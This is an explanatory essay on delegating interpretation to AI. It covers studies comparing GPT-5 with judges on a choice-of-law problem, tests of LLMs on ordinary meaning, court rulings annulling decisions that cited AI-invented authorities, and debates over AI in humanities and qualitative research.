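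In some areas of law, people may mostly want judges to stick to the legal test. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail in New York, where judges were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that replacing judges' decisions with a statistical model's predictions could cut jailing by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered how serious the charge was. Posner and Saran point out that few legal questions depend on one measurable quantity, and that in most states judges are supposed to weigh several factors even for bail.

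### Which state's law applies

Because a war crimes appeal is unusual, Posner and Saran used a routine case in *Silicon Formalism*, one that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. In it, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

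The experiment varied three things, each with two options, to make eight versions (a 2×2×2 design). The first was the court, which was in either Wyoming or South Dakota. A Wyoming court follows a rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. The second was geography, with the accident in Kansas and the friends' homes in Nebraska, or the reverse. The third was which of the two friends deserved more sympathy, with one a paramedic, for example, and the other a drug dealer.

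GPT-5, which decided each version 25 times, always gave the designated answer. The judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Sympathy had no clear effect on either. Under the rule, 10 of 13 judges (77%) gave the designated answer, compared with 22 of 48 (46%) under the standard. Lawyers would expect a difference in this direction, but with only 13 judges under the rule, Posner and Saran don't treat it as statistically significant.

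| Court's law | Designated answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Rule | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges avoided the cap more often than the law required. They applied it in 32% of cases where Kansas law was the designated answer and 30% where it wasn't, so the designated law made almost no difference to how often Parker received the full amount. Posner and Saran think many of the judges found it unjust to limit compensation for such terrible injuries. This is different from sympathy, since someone can think a drug dealer deserves full compensation without liking him. Judges outside the experiment have shown the same dislike of caps, and 14 state supreme courts have struck them down. The two judges who avoided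 the cap under the Wyoming rule openly relied on a public policy exception.

### Discretion or error

Posner and Saran doubt that every departure from the designated answer was a mistake. Under South Dakota's standard, judges consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live, and where their relationship is centred. An official comment adds that the law of a shared home state is "likely" to be the right choice, and both South Dakota precedents in the file applied that law. Klerman and Spamann concluded that South Dakota's courts had more or less turned the standard into a rule. Posner and Saran think the standard still allows a judge to choose differently, for instance because one state's law is better. If so, some of the judges were using discretion the law gave them.

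Posner and Saran quote a judge who applied Kansas law although both friends had lived in Nebraska. The judge reasoned that the two had no special relationship such as marriage, that the car came from a Kansas rental company, and that Parker had spent a long time in hospital in Kansas. The judge found the argument from a shared home "trivial" compared with these connections. Applying a standard requires weighing connections in this way. But the judge also suggested that Rodgers had been in Nebraska only because of a prison sentence. Posner and Saran list this as a factual error in their appendix, because according to the file he had always lived there.

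Such mistakes were common. Judges departed from the designated answer under the standard 26 times, and in 14 of those decisions they said the friends lived in different states. Rodgers had moved away after the accident, but the legal test is where people lived when it happened. So the caveat is right in principle but doesn't justify most of the departures. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes in a real courtroom.

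The caveat also affects GPT-5's perfect score. If South Dakota's standard allows two answers, GPT-5 chose the same one 100 times out of 100. That consistency is impressive, but a group of good judges might have split between the two answers.

The Wyoming half of the experiment hardly tests judgement, because an explicit rule settles each case, but the South Dakota half, which uses a standard, could. GPT-5's written reasons there look like those of someone exercising judgement. In the version Posner and Saran quote, it located the friendship in Nebraska, explained why Rodgers's later move didn't matter, and distinguished a Hawaiian case that the other side had cited. But a model that had only learned to apply the law of the shared home under this standard would have reached the same 100 results. The South Dakota cases alone would not have exposed the failure of an older model, GPT-4.1, which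 gave the designated answer every time under the standard and never under the rule, apparently because it chose the law of the shared home whatever the court's law was.

GPT-5 did better than that, since it switched correctly between the two courts. Researchers could test whether it also weighs the connections within a standard by gradually weakening the link with the home state. For example, the friends could become strangers who both grew up in Nebraska but have worked in Kansas for years. A model that exercises judgement should change its answer at some point and be able to explain why. Patel and colleagues found that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule, so GPT-5 might fail this test.

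### What words ordinarily mean

Some judges have already used chatbots to interpret legal language. American courts often read words in statutes and contracts as ordinary English speakers would. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the parties disputed whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", which his insurance covered. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the word. In *United States v. Deleon*, he asked about "physically restrained" because the court had to decide whether the phrase describes someone held at gunpoint. He argued that models can help show how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads. In *Deleon*, he described them more modestly, as an aid alongside dictionaries.

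Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this argument on 138 invented insurance disputes. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged whether the policy covered the loss, giving about 30 answers per dispute. The researchers put the same disputes to 15 models and worded each question in nine ways, for example by reversing the order of "yes or no" or asking whether the model disagreed that the person was covered.

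Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 model-dispute pairs. When asked the simplest question, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. GPT-4 came closest to people's answers. With its best wording, its scores accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.60). Even when the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for its scores, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

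In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that she was covered, but only 17% of people agreed.

Some of the wordings were unfair. Most people would hesitate if asked whether they disagree that John is not covered, and nobody tested how consistently people answer all nine versions. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous only a third of the time. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Apart from GPT-4, they were fairly small or had little post-training, because the researchers wanted to test Newsom's claim that a huge amount of training text is enough. The results are good evidence against that claim but weak evidence about current commercial systems. Purushothama and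 colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and others, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording but still didn't match people's answers well.

The dispute is partly about what to compare a model with. Purushothama and colleagues think judges shouldn't trust a tool that gets about one question in six wrong and gives no reliable sign of which answers are wrong. The legal scholar Martínez got similar figures for GPT-4 using disputes from real cases, but concluded that models can track ordinary opinion at least as well as courts do. Both can be right, because the intuition judges have long relied on may also be a poor guide to what most people think. But a lawyer can keep rewording a question to a chatbot until the answer suits the client, which isn't possible with a judge's intuition.

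Newsom wanted to know how people use the word "landscaping", but he asked for a definition, and a model may respond mostly by summarising what dictionaries and other writers say about the word. People's definitions can also be a poor guide to how they would settle the trampoline case. A survey is a sensible standard for a correct answer here, unlike with Blake, because the legal question is about what ordinary speakers think. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested polling 100 of them. A model can be a cheap substitute for such a poll only if somebody has checked it against real polls.

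### An award with no real authorities

Some people who decide cases appear to have used AI for more than the meaning of a word. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) arose from a care provider's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars. The provider's agreement gave it 90 days to dispute a refusal to pay, and it had waited nearly three years. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. The provider and its association asked the court to annul his decision, arguing that a contract can't shorten a legal time limit and that he had delegated part of the decision to AI.

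Courts in Quebec can't annul an arbitrator's award just because it is wrong. The Quebec Superior Court noted, quoting an earlier case, that even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award stands, so it rejected the argument about time limits. The second argument succeeded because, as Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) explains, every legal authority in the award was invented, including three court decisions and an article attributed to a real professor. Justice Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had improperly delegated his decision-making power to AI, and annulled the award in April 2026.

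So the court objected to delegation, citing the false references as evidence of it, but did not ban AI. Sheehan compared AI tools to law clerks, who may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning. He added that an award with a few bad references might survive if AI had only a minor role. According to Sookman (2026) in *AI ethics*, the underlying principle is that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. In *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, Sara Blake (2026) reports that the court also worried that AI's rigid programmed logic doesn't suit decisions that require discretion. GPT-5's results under the South Dakota standard give that worry some support, although nobody programmed its answers as rules.

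Jeanniot gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*. He said he had reached and written the decision himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. If that is true, "delegation" isn't quite the right word, because he had decided the case himself, but the award no longer gave the parties reasons they could rely on. The court had good grounds to annul the award either way, because nobody could tell from reading it which account was correct.

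People have also complained about delegation to human assistants. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an arbitration award under the arbitrator's direction in 1999, as a trainee lawyer in South Africa. The losing side discovered this from the bill and went to court. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award, partly because the parties had agreed that the arbitrator could use an assistant. It said the ultimate question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment". An arbitrator could pass this test by telling a model what to conclude and then rewriting its draft, but not by accepting the model's conclusion.

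### Invented cases in South Africa and India

In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father pursued an appeal. Both sides then agreed that the acting judge's decision contained 11 faulty references, none of which the mother's lawyer had supplied. Some quotations came from the wrong cases, and one case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, did not exist.

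Two of the three appeal judges thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding because the acting judge hadn't yet had a chance to respond. The court therefore didn't rule that a judge had delegated a decision to AI. Judge Opperman objected that the decision rested on things that aren't law. In her view, law must be something other people can find and check. She therefore considered the order afresh using real authorities, and agreed with her colleagues that the father's appeal should fail.

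She said that if there had been proof that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to have a court hear his case. On this view, delegating the decision is wrong even if the machine decides correctly. She looked for reported cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had delegated legal reasoning to AI, and found none.

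Opperman also quoted a stricter ruling, which the Supreme Court of India gave on 2 July 2026 in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*. The court set aside a company law tribunal's decision that relied on invented precedents. It declared such a decision "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the false material made no difference to the outcome. The judges objected to fake authorities and said that their ruling had no bearing on the rightful use of AI.

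The Indian court had in effect adopted a rule that any invented precedent in the reasoning invalidates the decision. Quebec's court used a standard, under which judges weigh how serious the failing was and how much it affected the award. The Indian rule is easier to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. But in the Johannesburg case, it would have overturned an order that all three appeal judges thought was right for the children. The Quebec standard avoids this but leaves unclear how many false citations are too many.

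### Delegation that leaves no trace

Parties can also agree to use AI for much of an arbitration. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), the Master of the Rolls, a senior English judge, described a service that the American Arbitration Association launched in late 2025 for construction disputes that need no witnesses. An AI system assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews. This answers the Quebec court's concern about choosing one's arbitrator, because the parties know what they are choosing. Their agreement might not be enough everywhere, however. Mayer Brown notes that under French law only a natural person can act as an arbitrator, so a French court could annul an award if it found that the human reviewer had merely signed it.

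Such a finding would be hard to make. *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (Simson, June 2026) asked how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI without invented cases to reveal it. In Quebec, South Africa and India, false citations alerted people to it. Yet when Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the full file, including the text of every authority, they found no invented cases in its opinions, which they considered clear and accurate. If a judge pasted one of those opinions into a ruling, the losing side would have no invented cases to find.

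## Which interpretive work to hand over, and what is lost or gained

Courts have rules about who may decide a case, but scholars and ordinary readers mostly have to decide for themselves how much interpretation to give to a machine. The quality of the machine's work is only one consideration. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, argued in 1976 that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. He came to this view after writing one of the first chatbots.

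### Weizenbaum's argument

Weizenbaum built the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who reflects a patient's statements back to them. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, it answered "Your boyfriend made you come here". In the introduction to *Computer Power and Human Reason* (reprinted in *Computers and People*, 1976), he recalls that his secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists' reactions also shocked him. One group imagined a computer system that could handle several hundred patients an hour, and described a human therapist as "an information processor and decision maker".

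The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, boiled the book down to an informal argument:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language can't describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

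Suppose a machine did one of these tasks well, and its patients recovered as often as a good therapist's and said they felt understood. The second premise could still be true, but only because full understanding is such a high standard. No therapist fully understands a patient either, and Weizenbaum himself wrote that people share the contexts that language depends on only to a limited extent. If treating patients without fully understanding them meant treating them as less than whole people, human therapists would be doing that too. Buchanan also doubts that the first premise holds everywhere. Voters, for example, usually don't want the people who count their ballots to know who they are.

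Another of Weizenbaum's arguments does depend on how good computers are. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* quotes him as saying that we have no way "now" of making computers wise, so we should not "now" give them tasks that demand wisdom. A machine that repeatedly decided wisely would cast doubt on this argument, which is close to Brian Cantwell Smith's fear about reckoning.

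Weizenbaum gave his best argument in an exchange with John McCarthy, who couldn't see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what patients lost by it. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, much as he thought many surgeons come to see everyone after years of cutting and sewing. A machine could have this effect even if it were very good at curing people.

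Weizenbaum's fear is a claim about patients, so evidence could count against it. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) reports a survey of American teenagers in which 31% of those who regularly used AI companions found talking to them at least as satisfying as talking to people. That figure doesn't show how they see themselves, and Weizenbaum would probably have taken their satisfaction as a bad sign. But if unhappy and happy users both count as confirming his fear, it is hard to know what would count against it.

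Weizenbaum wanted to rule out machines for work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". That would exclude them from listening to a widow describe her husband's last illness, but not from dating a manuscript. Reading a poem is harder to place. The reader may be attending to another person, the poet, but a dead poet such as Blake can't be hurt if nobody does.

### Wanting the answer and wanting to read

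The philosopher Peter Levine, in *why the humanities could never be automated*, thinks reading a poem is much closer to listening to the widow. People want to know some things for practical reasons, such as whether a vaccine works, and other things out of curiosity. But when you ask a friend how she is, you mainly owe her your attention, which you can't give by sending someone else to find out. Levine says reading Shakespeare is similar. It can't benefit Shakespeare, but attending to him and his characters turns readers' thoughts away from themselves and loosens their attachment to their prejudices. If this is the purpose of the humanities, he concludes, we cannot outsource them to machines "or even to other human beings".

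The last phrase shows that his argument applies to handing reading over to anyone, not only to a computer. A student who pays a brilliant friend to read *Othello* for her has missed as much as one who asks a language model. Levine therefore doesn't need to show that a model's reading is bad or meaningless, and a better model would not weaken his case.

He admits that scholars also look for answers, as when they date a painting or correct a text, and he is happy to give machines some of this work. He can't read Pali, so he has used Claude to define the Pali words in passages of Indian philosophy. But he thinks scholarship ultimately matters because it enriches people's experience of the works, so letting a model do the reading would be like having a machine lift barbells for us.

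Henry Oliver (2026), in *AI and the future of the humanities*, values the answers more highly. He doesn't mention Levine, but replies to a related defence of the humanities, which holds that we want to know what people think, not what machines think. He doubted a claim he had read that the phrase "self-command" was not widely used in eighteenth-century moral writing outside Adam Smith's work. He spent about 45 minutes questioning Claude and GPT-6 Astra about it instead of going to the primary texts. Oliver says he just wants the truth on a question like this, and he wonders how long people will choose to know less so that their knowledge comes from human work.

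In practice, Oliver and Levine use AI in similar ways. Oliver prefers to read things for himself, and says he looks at more scholarly papers when he asks Claude for suggestions. They disagree about why a fact about "self-command" is worth having. Levine thinks it would have to improve somebody's reading of Smith or Jane Austen. That seems too strict, because people can reasonably want to know the history of a phrase for its own sake. But the fact would still have to be correct, and Oliver doesn't say what the models answered or how he checked it.

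Even a task done for its answer can have other benefits. Anyone who searches *Sense and Sensibility* by hand for "self-command" will come across Marianne's opinion that self-command is impossible for people with strong affections and no credit to people with calm ones. The joke is at her expense, though perhaps not entirely, and a reader may stop to wonder how far Austen agrees with her. A list of authors and dates would answer Oliver's question, but it wouldn't lead a reader to wonder about Austen's view. He expects less scholarship and more criticism in the long run, because finding out what people said will be hard to justify economically unless it serves some larger judgement. If he is right, critics will have fewer of these accidental discoveries to work with.

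In *Humanities in the Time of AI*, Laurent Dubreuil (2025) lists tasks that AI could already do at an acceptable student level in 2023 and 2024, including summaries, balanced overviews, passable translations and identifying what others have already identified. He thinks scholars were wrong ever to treat these tasks as their ultimate purpose, so he partly welcomes the machines that expose the mistake. He argues that scholarship at its best creates, whereas AI generates more of what people have already said. A machine can write a pastiche of Gertrude Stein, he says, but that is different from creating her style.

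This is a high standard, and Dubreuil accepts that creation is rare even among people. It would therefore allow scholars to delegate most of their ordinary work. That could be a mistake if they learn to create by doing the ordinary work first, and someone who has never had to summarise a difficult book may be slow to notice what every summary leaves out. Unlike Levine's argument, Dubreuil's also depends on a limit to what machines can do. That limit would be difficult to test, because a critic can describe almost any new reading as a rearrangement of old ones, much as Barthes described everything that human authors write.

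### Four hundred readers and three poems

Levine's barbell comparison suggests that readers who get help from a machine will miss some of the experience. Zhi and colleagues tested a similar idea in their experiment on close reading. They asked 400 Americans to interpret three poems, by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes. Each person read a poem alone. They then picked out a striking word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's perspective and an element of style, and explained in two or three sentences what each contributed.

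Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned readers to work without AI, with one interpretation by GPT-4o on the screen, or with three, two of which they had to click to see. Graders scored the explanations from 1 to 5, and the readers rated their enjoyment of the poem and their confidence in interpreting it from 1 to 7. The averages for the group with three interpretations combine the researchers' figures for its subgroups.

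| | No AI | One AI interpretation | Three AI interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of interpretation | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| Enjoyment | 5.49 | 5.91 | 5.36 |
| Confidence | 5.59 | 5.92 | 5.33 |

Seeing one AI interpretation improved people's work and their enjoyment of it. Seeing three improved the work less, and the small drops in enjoyment and confidence could be due to chance. Some people who saw three said they felt they were competing with the AI, and one called it "a threat that I had to do better than". Another said the AI had left them nothing to add.

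Only readers who had never taken a college humanities course enjoyed the poems more with AI. Three interpretations made more experienced readers less confident. So AI seems to have helped people who might otherwise have been stuck, as a teacher's example can. This counts against a strict version of the barbell comparison, in which any help takes away from the exercise.

But Levine was defending attention, not enjoyment. The study has only a rough measure of attention, the share of time people kept their cursor over the poem while they worked. That share was 13.5% without AI and 9.9% with one interpretation. This is weak evidence, since people can read a poem without pointing at it, but readers given an interpretation may have paid less attention to the poems even if they enjoyed them more.

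The effect of relying heavily on AI is harder to judge. In the group shown one interpretation, 15% of responses reproduced the AI's text exactly. These scored 3.56 for quality, not far below GPT-4o's own 4.00, and the people who submitted them rated their enjoyment at 4.96. The 59% of responses that overlapped least with the AI's text scored only 2.30 for quality, but their writers rated their enjoyment at 6.12. These figures don't show that copying makes a poem less enjoyable, because the researchers assigned people to see an interpretation, not to copy it. Someone who disliked the poem, or wanted to finish the hour's paid work quickly, had a reason to copy and would probably have given a low rating anyway.

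The higher scores are also ambiguous, because a grader who marks a copied explanation is marking GPT-4o's work. Copying can't explain all of the improvement, since people who said they hadn't used the interpretation still averaged 2.19, well above the group without AI. They may have learned from the example, or used it more than they admitted. Zhi and colleagues didn't test whether anyone read better once the AI was taken away, so a teacher can't tell from these results whether to allow it. The readers also worked on short tasks with prepared interpretations, and spending a term discussing novels with a chatbot might affect a student quite differently.

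### Research that depends on who does it

Social scientists who study interviews have argued most fiercely about delegation. They usually begin by coding, which means labelling passages by topic, and then group the codes into themes. In reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher also examines how her background and assumptions shape her findings. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, December 2025), an open letter from 419 researchers in 32 countries, holds that this kind of analysis requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher".

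Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, summarises the letter's three reasons: generative AI can't make meaning, people need to do qualitative research themselves, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content. The first reason is about whether a machine's states mean anything to it, which is a separate question from whether its codes are good. The third is a serious objection to AI in general, but it applies as much to using AI to look up Pali words as to using it for interpretation.

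The second reason is the strongest for this kind of research. If the method consists partly of a researcher examining her own part in the reading, a model can't do that for her. This conclusion is nearly true by definition, and it applies only to methods of this type. It also doesn't rule out every use of AI, because the researcher can do that examination herself and still use a model for other tasks.

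According to James Goh's *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (2026), the letter nevertheless calls AI "inappropriate in all phases" of reflexive analysis. Goh says the claim about meaning contradicts what researchers find when they use the tools carefully. He may be right that professional identity influenced the signatories, but that wouldn't make their reasons bad. In *Beyond Binary Positions* (2026), Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues worry that a blanket rejection will cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that generative AI isn't a single method, since researchers can configure many open models for their own purposes. They argue that models can support reflexive analysis without replacing judgement.

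The most useful reply to the letter is Trisha Greenhalgh's *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*. She shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. She asks instead whose judgement determines what a study concludes (who has epistemic authority), and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis.

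Comparisons between models and human coders can't settle this argument. Models agree closely with people on clear texts, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to apply a fixed set of codes. But reflexive analysis is supposed to depend on who does it, so two good researchers may reasonably disagree, and matching one of them wouldn't show that a model had done the analysis well.

### Describing culture at scale

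*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues, contrary to the open letter, that models could allow institutions to take more account of what things mean to people. It begins with the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of thick description. A thin description records what happened without its context, while a thick one explains what it meant to the people involved. On the Trobriand Islands, people crossed dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A thin description would make these trades look pointless, but the objects symbolized achievement and standing.

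Large organisations mostly rely on thin descriptions because they need to compare many people in the same terms. A hospital system counts readmissions, for example, and a music service counts clicks but can't tell whether someone plays a song for the words or the beat. Kommers and colleagues argue that choosing better numbers won't solve this problem. Thick descriptions would help, but until recently only people could write and assess them, so there were never enough. Language models could now do at least part of this work. Their argument doesn't require models to understand anything, and they explicitly set that question aside.

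The paper proposes this without demonstrating it, and acknowledges some of the difficulties. A system would have to preserve context, allow for several interpretations, and combine the perspective of people who live in a culture with that of more distant observers. Preserving context may be the hardest of these. Even a model with data on where a thumbs-up is friendly and where it is insulting can't identify which was meant if nobody recorded where the people were or how they knew each other. The descriptions would also be hard to use. A health minister can't read 100,000 thick descriptions, so someone will summarise or count them, and much of the detail will disappear again.

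### Five hundred interviews

Suppose a health charity has recorded hour-long interviews with 500 people who look after a relative at home and wants to know how they are coping. At about 9,000 words each, the transcripts come to 4.5 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 300 hours, or eight working weeks, to read them once without coding anything.

The table applies three of the positions to this example. The entries are inferences from their defenders' general claims, since none of the defenders discusses these interviews.

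| Step | Open letter | Human-led analysis | Thick description at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the recordings | Unclear | Model | Model |
| Find every mention of sleep | Person | Model | Model |
| Apply codes that researchers wrote | Person | Model, with checks | Model |
| Suggest new codes | Person | Both | Model |
| Explain what carers meant | Person | Person | Model drafts, person reviews |
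| Decide what the study concludes | Person | Person | Person |

Signatories of the open letter might add that 500 interviews is too many. A researcher who spoke to 20 carers could read every transcript several times and think about why one of them annoyed her, which is a good way to find out what caring for a parent can be like. But the charity needs a large number of interviews to find out how many carers skip meals, or whether those in the countryside have different problems.

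Suppose that 25 of the carers say something like "Oh, I'm fine, you just get on with it", in a way that an experienced interviewer would take to mean they are not fine at all. A model codes all 25 as coping well. The researchers check its work by reading 50 transcripts chosen at random. On average, the sample will include two or three of the 25 carers, but there is about a one in four chance that it will include no more than one. The researchers could easily dismiss a single odd case and approve the coding.

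Researchers who had no model and time to read only 50 transcripts would be just as likely to miss the pattern, and they would have no quick way to look for it in the other 450. With the model's codes, they can read every passage labelled "coping well", which is much less than 4.5 million words. The model is therefore a real help when researchers use its codes to decide what to read, but a danger if they only spot-check it.

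Irace's *AI Does Not Judge* suggests that researchers can also use models without deferring to them by treating their outputs as objects of study. Where two models code the same sentence differently, the difference may reveal something about their training, and researchers know to read that sentence themselves. Agreement between models is less reassuring, because they can share the same error. Most of the 26 models that marked the Thai bar exam were generous in the same way, and several models could similarly all take "I'm fine" literally.

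### Who answers for the reading

All three positions leave the conclusion to a person, but putting a name on a report isn't enough to make someone answerable for it. *The Limits of Computation* recalls Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that nobody would be responsible any longer for what a machine says. Buchanan's review took from the book a test of a competent manager, who must understand the basis for a program's decisions and be able and willing to override them. He added that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions.

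Language models will explain any code on request, but their explanations of how they reached an answer can be wrong, so they may not meet that last condition. For interviews, the researchers need to be able to open a transcript, point to the words that support a reading and say why another reading is worse, but they don't necessarily need to know how the model worked. If a carer objects that she was being sarcastic, someone at the charity has to be able to check the passage and change the code. A researcher who has seen only the model's table of themes can't do this, just as the arbitrator in Quebec couldn't vouch for authorities he had never checked.

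The charity also has obligations to the carers besides accuracy. A woman who talks for an hour about her mother's dementia may have agreed to do so partly because she wanted someone to listen. In this example a person interviewed her, so letting a model code the transcript takes less away from her than Weizenbaum feared machine therapy would take from patients. The charity should still tell her beforehand what a model will do with her words. If a chatbot had also conducted the interview, no person might have heard what she said.
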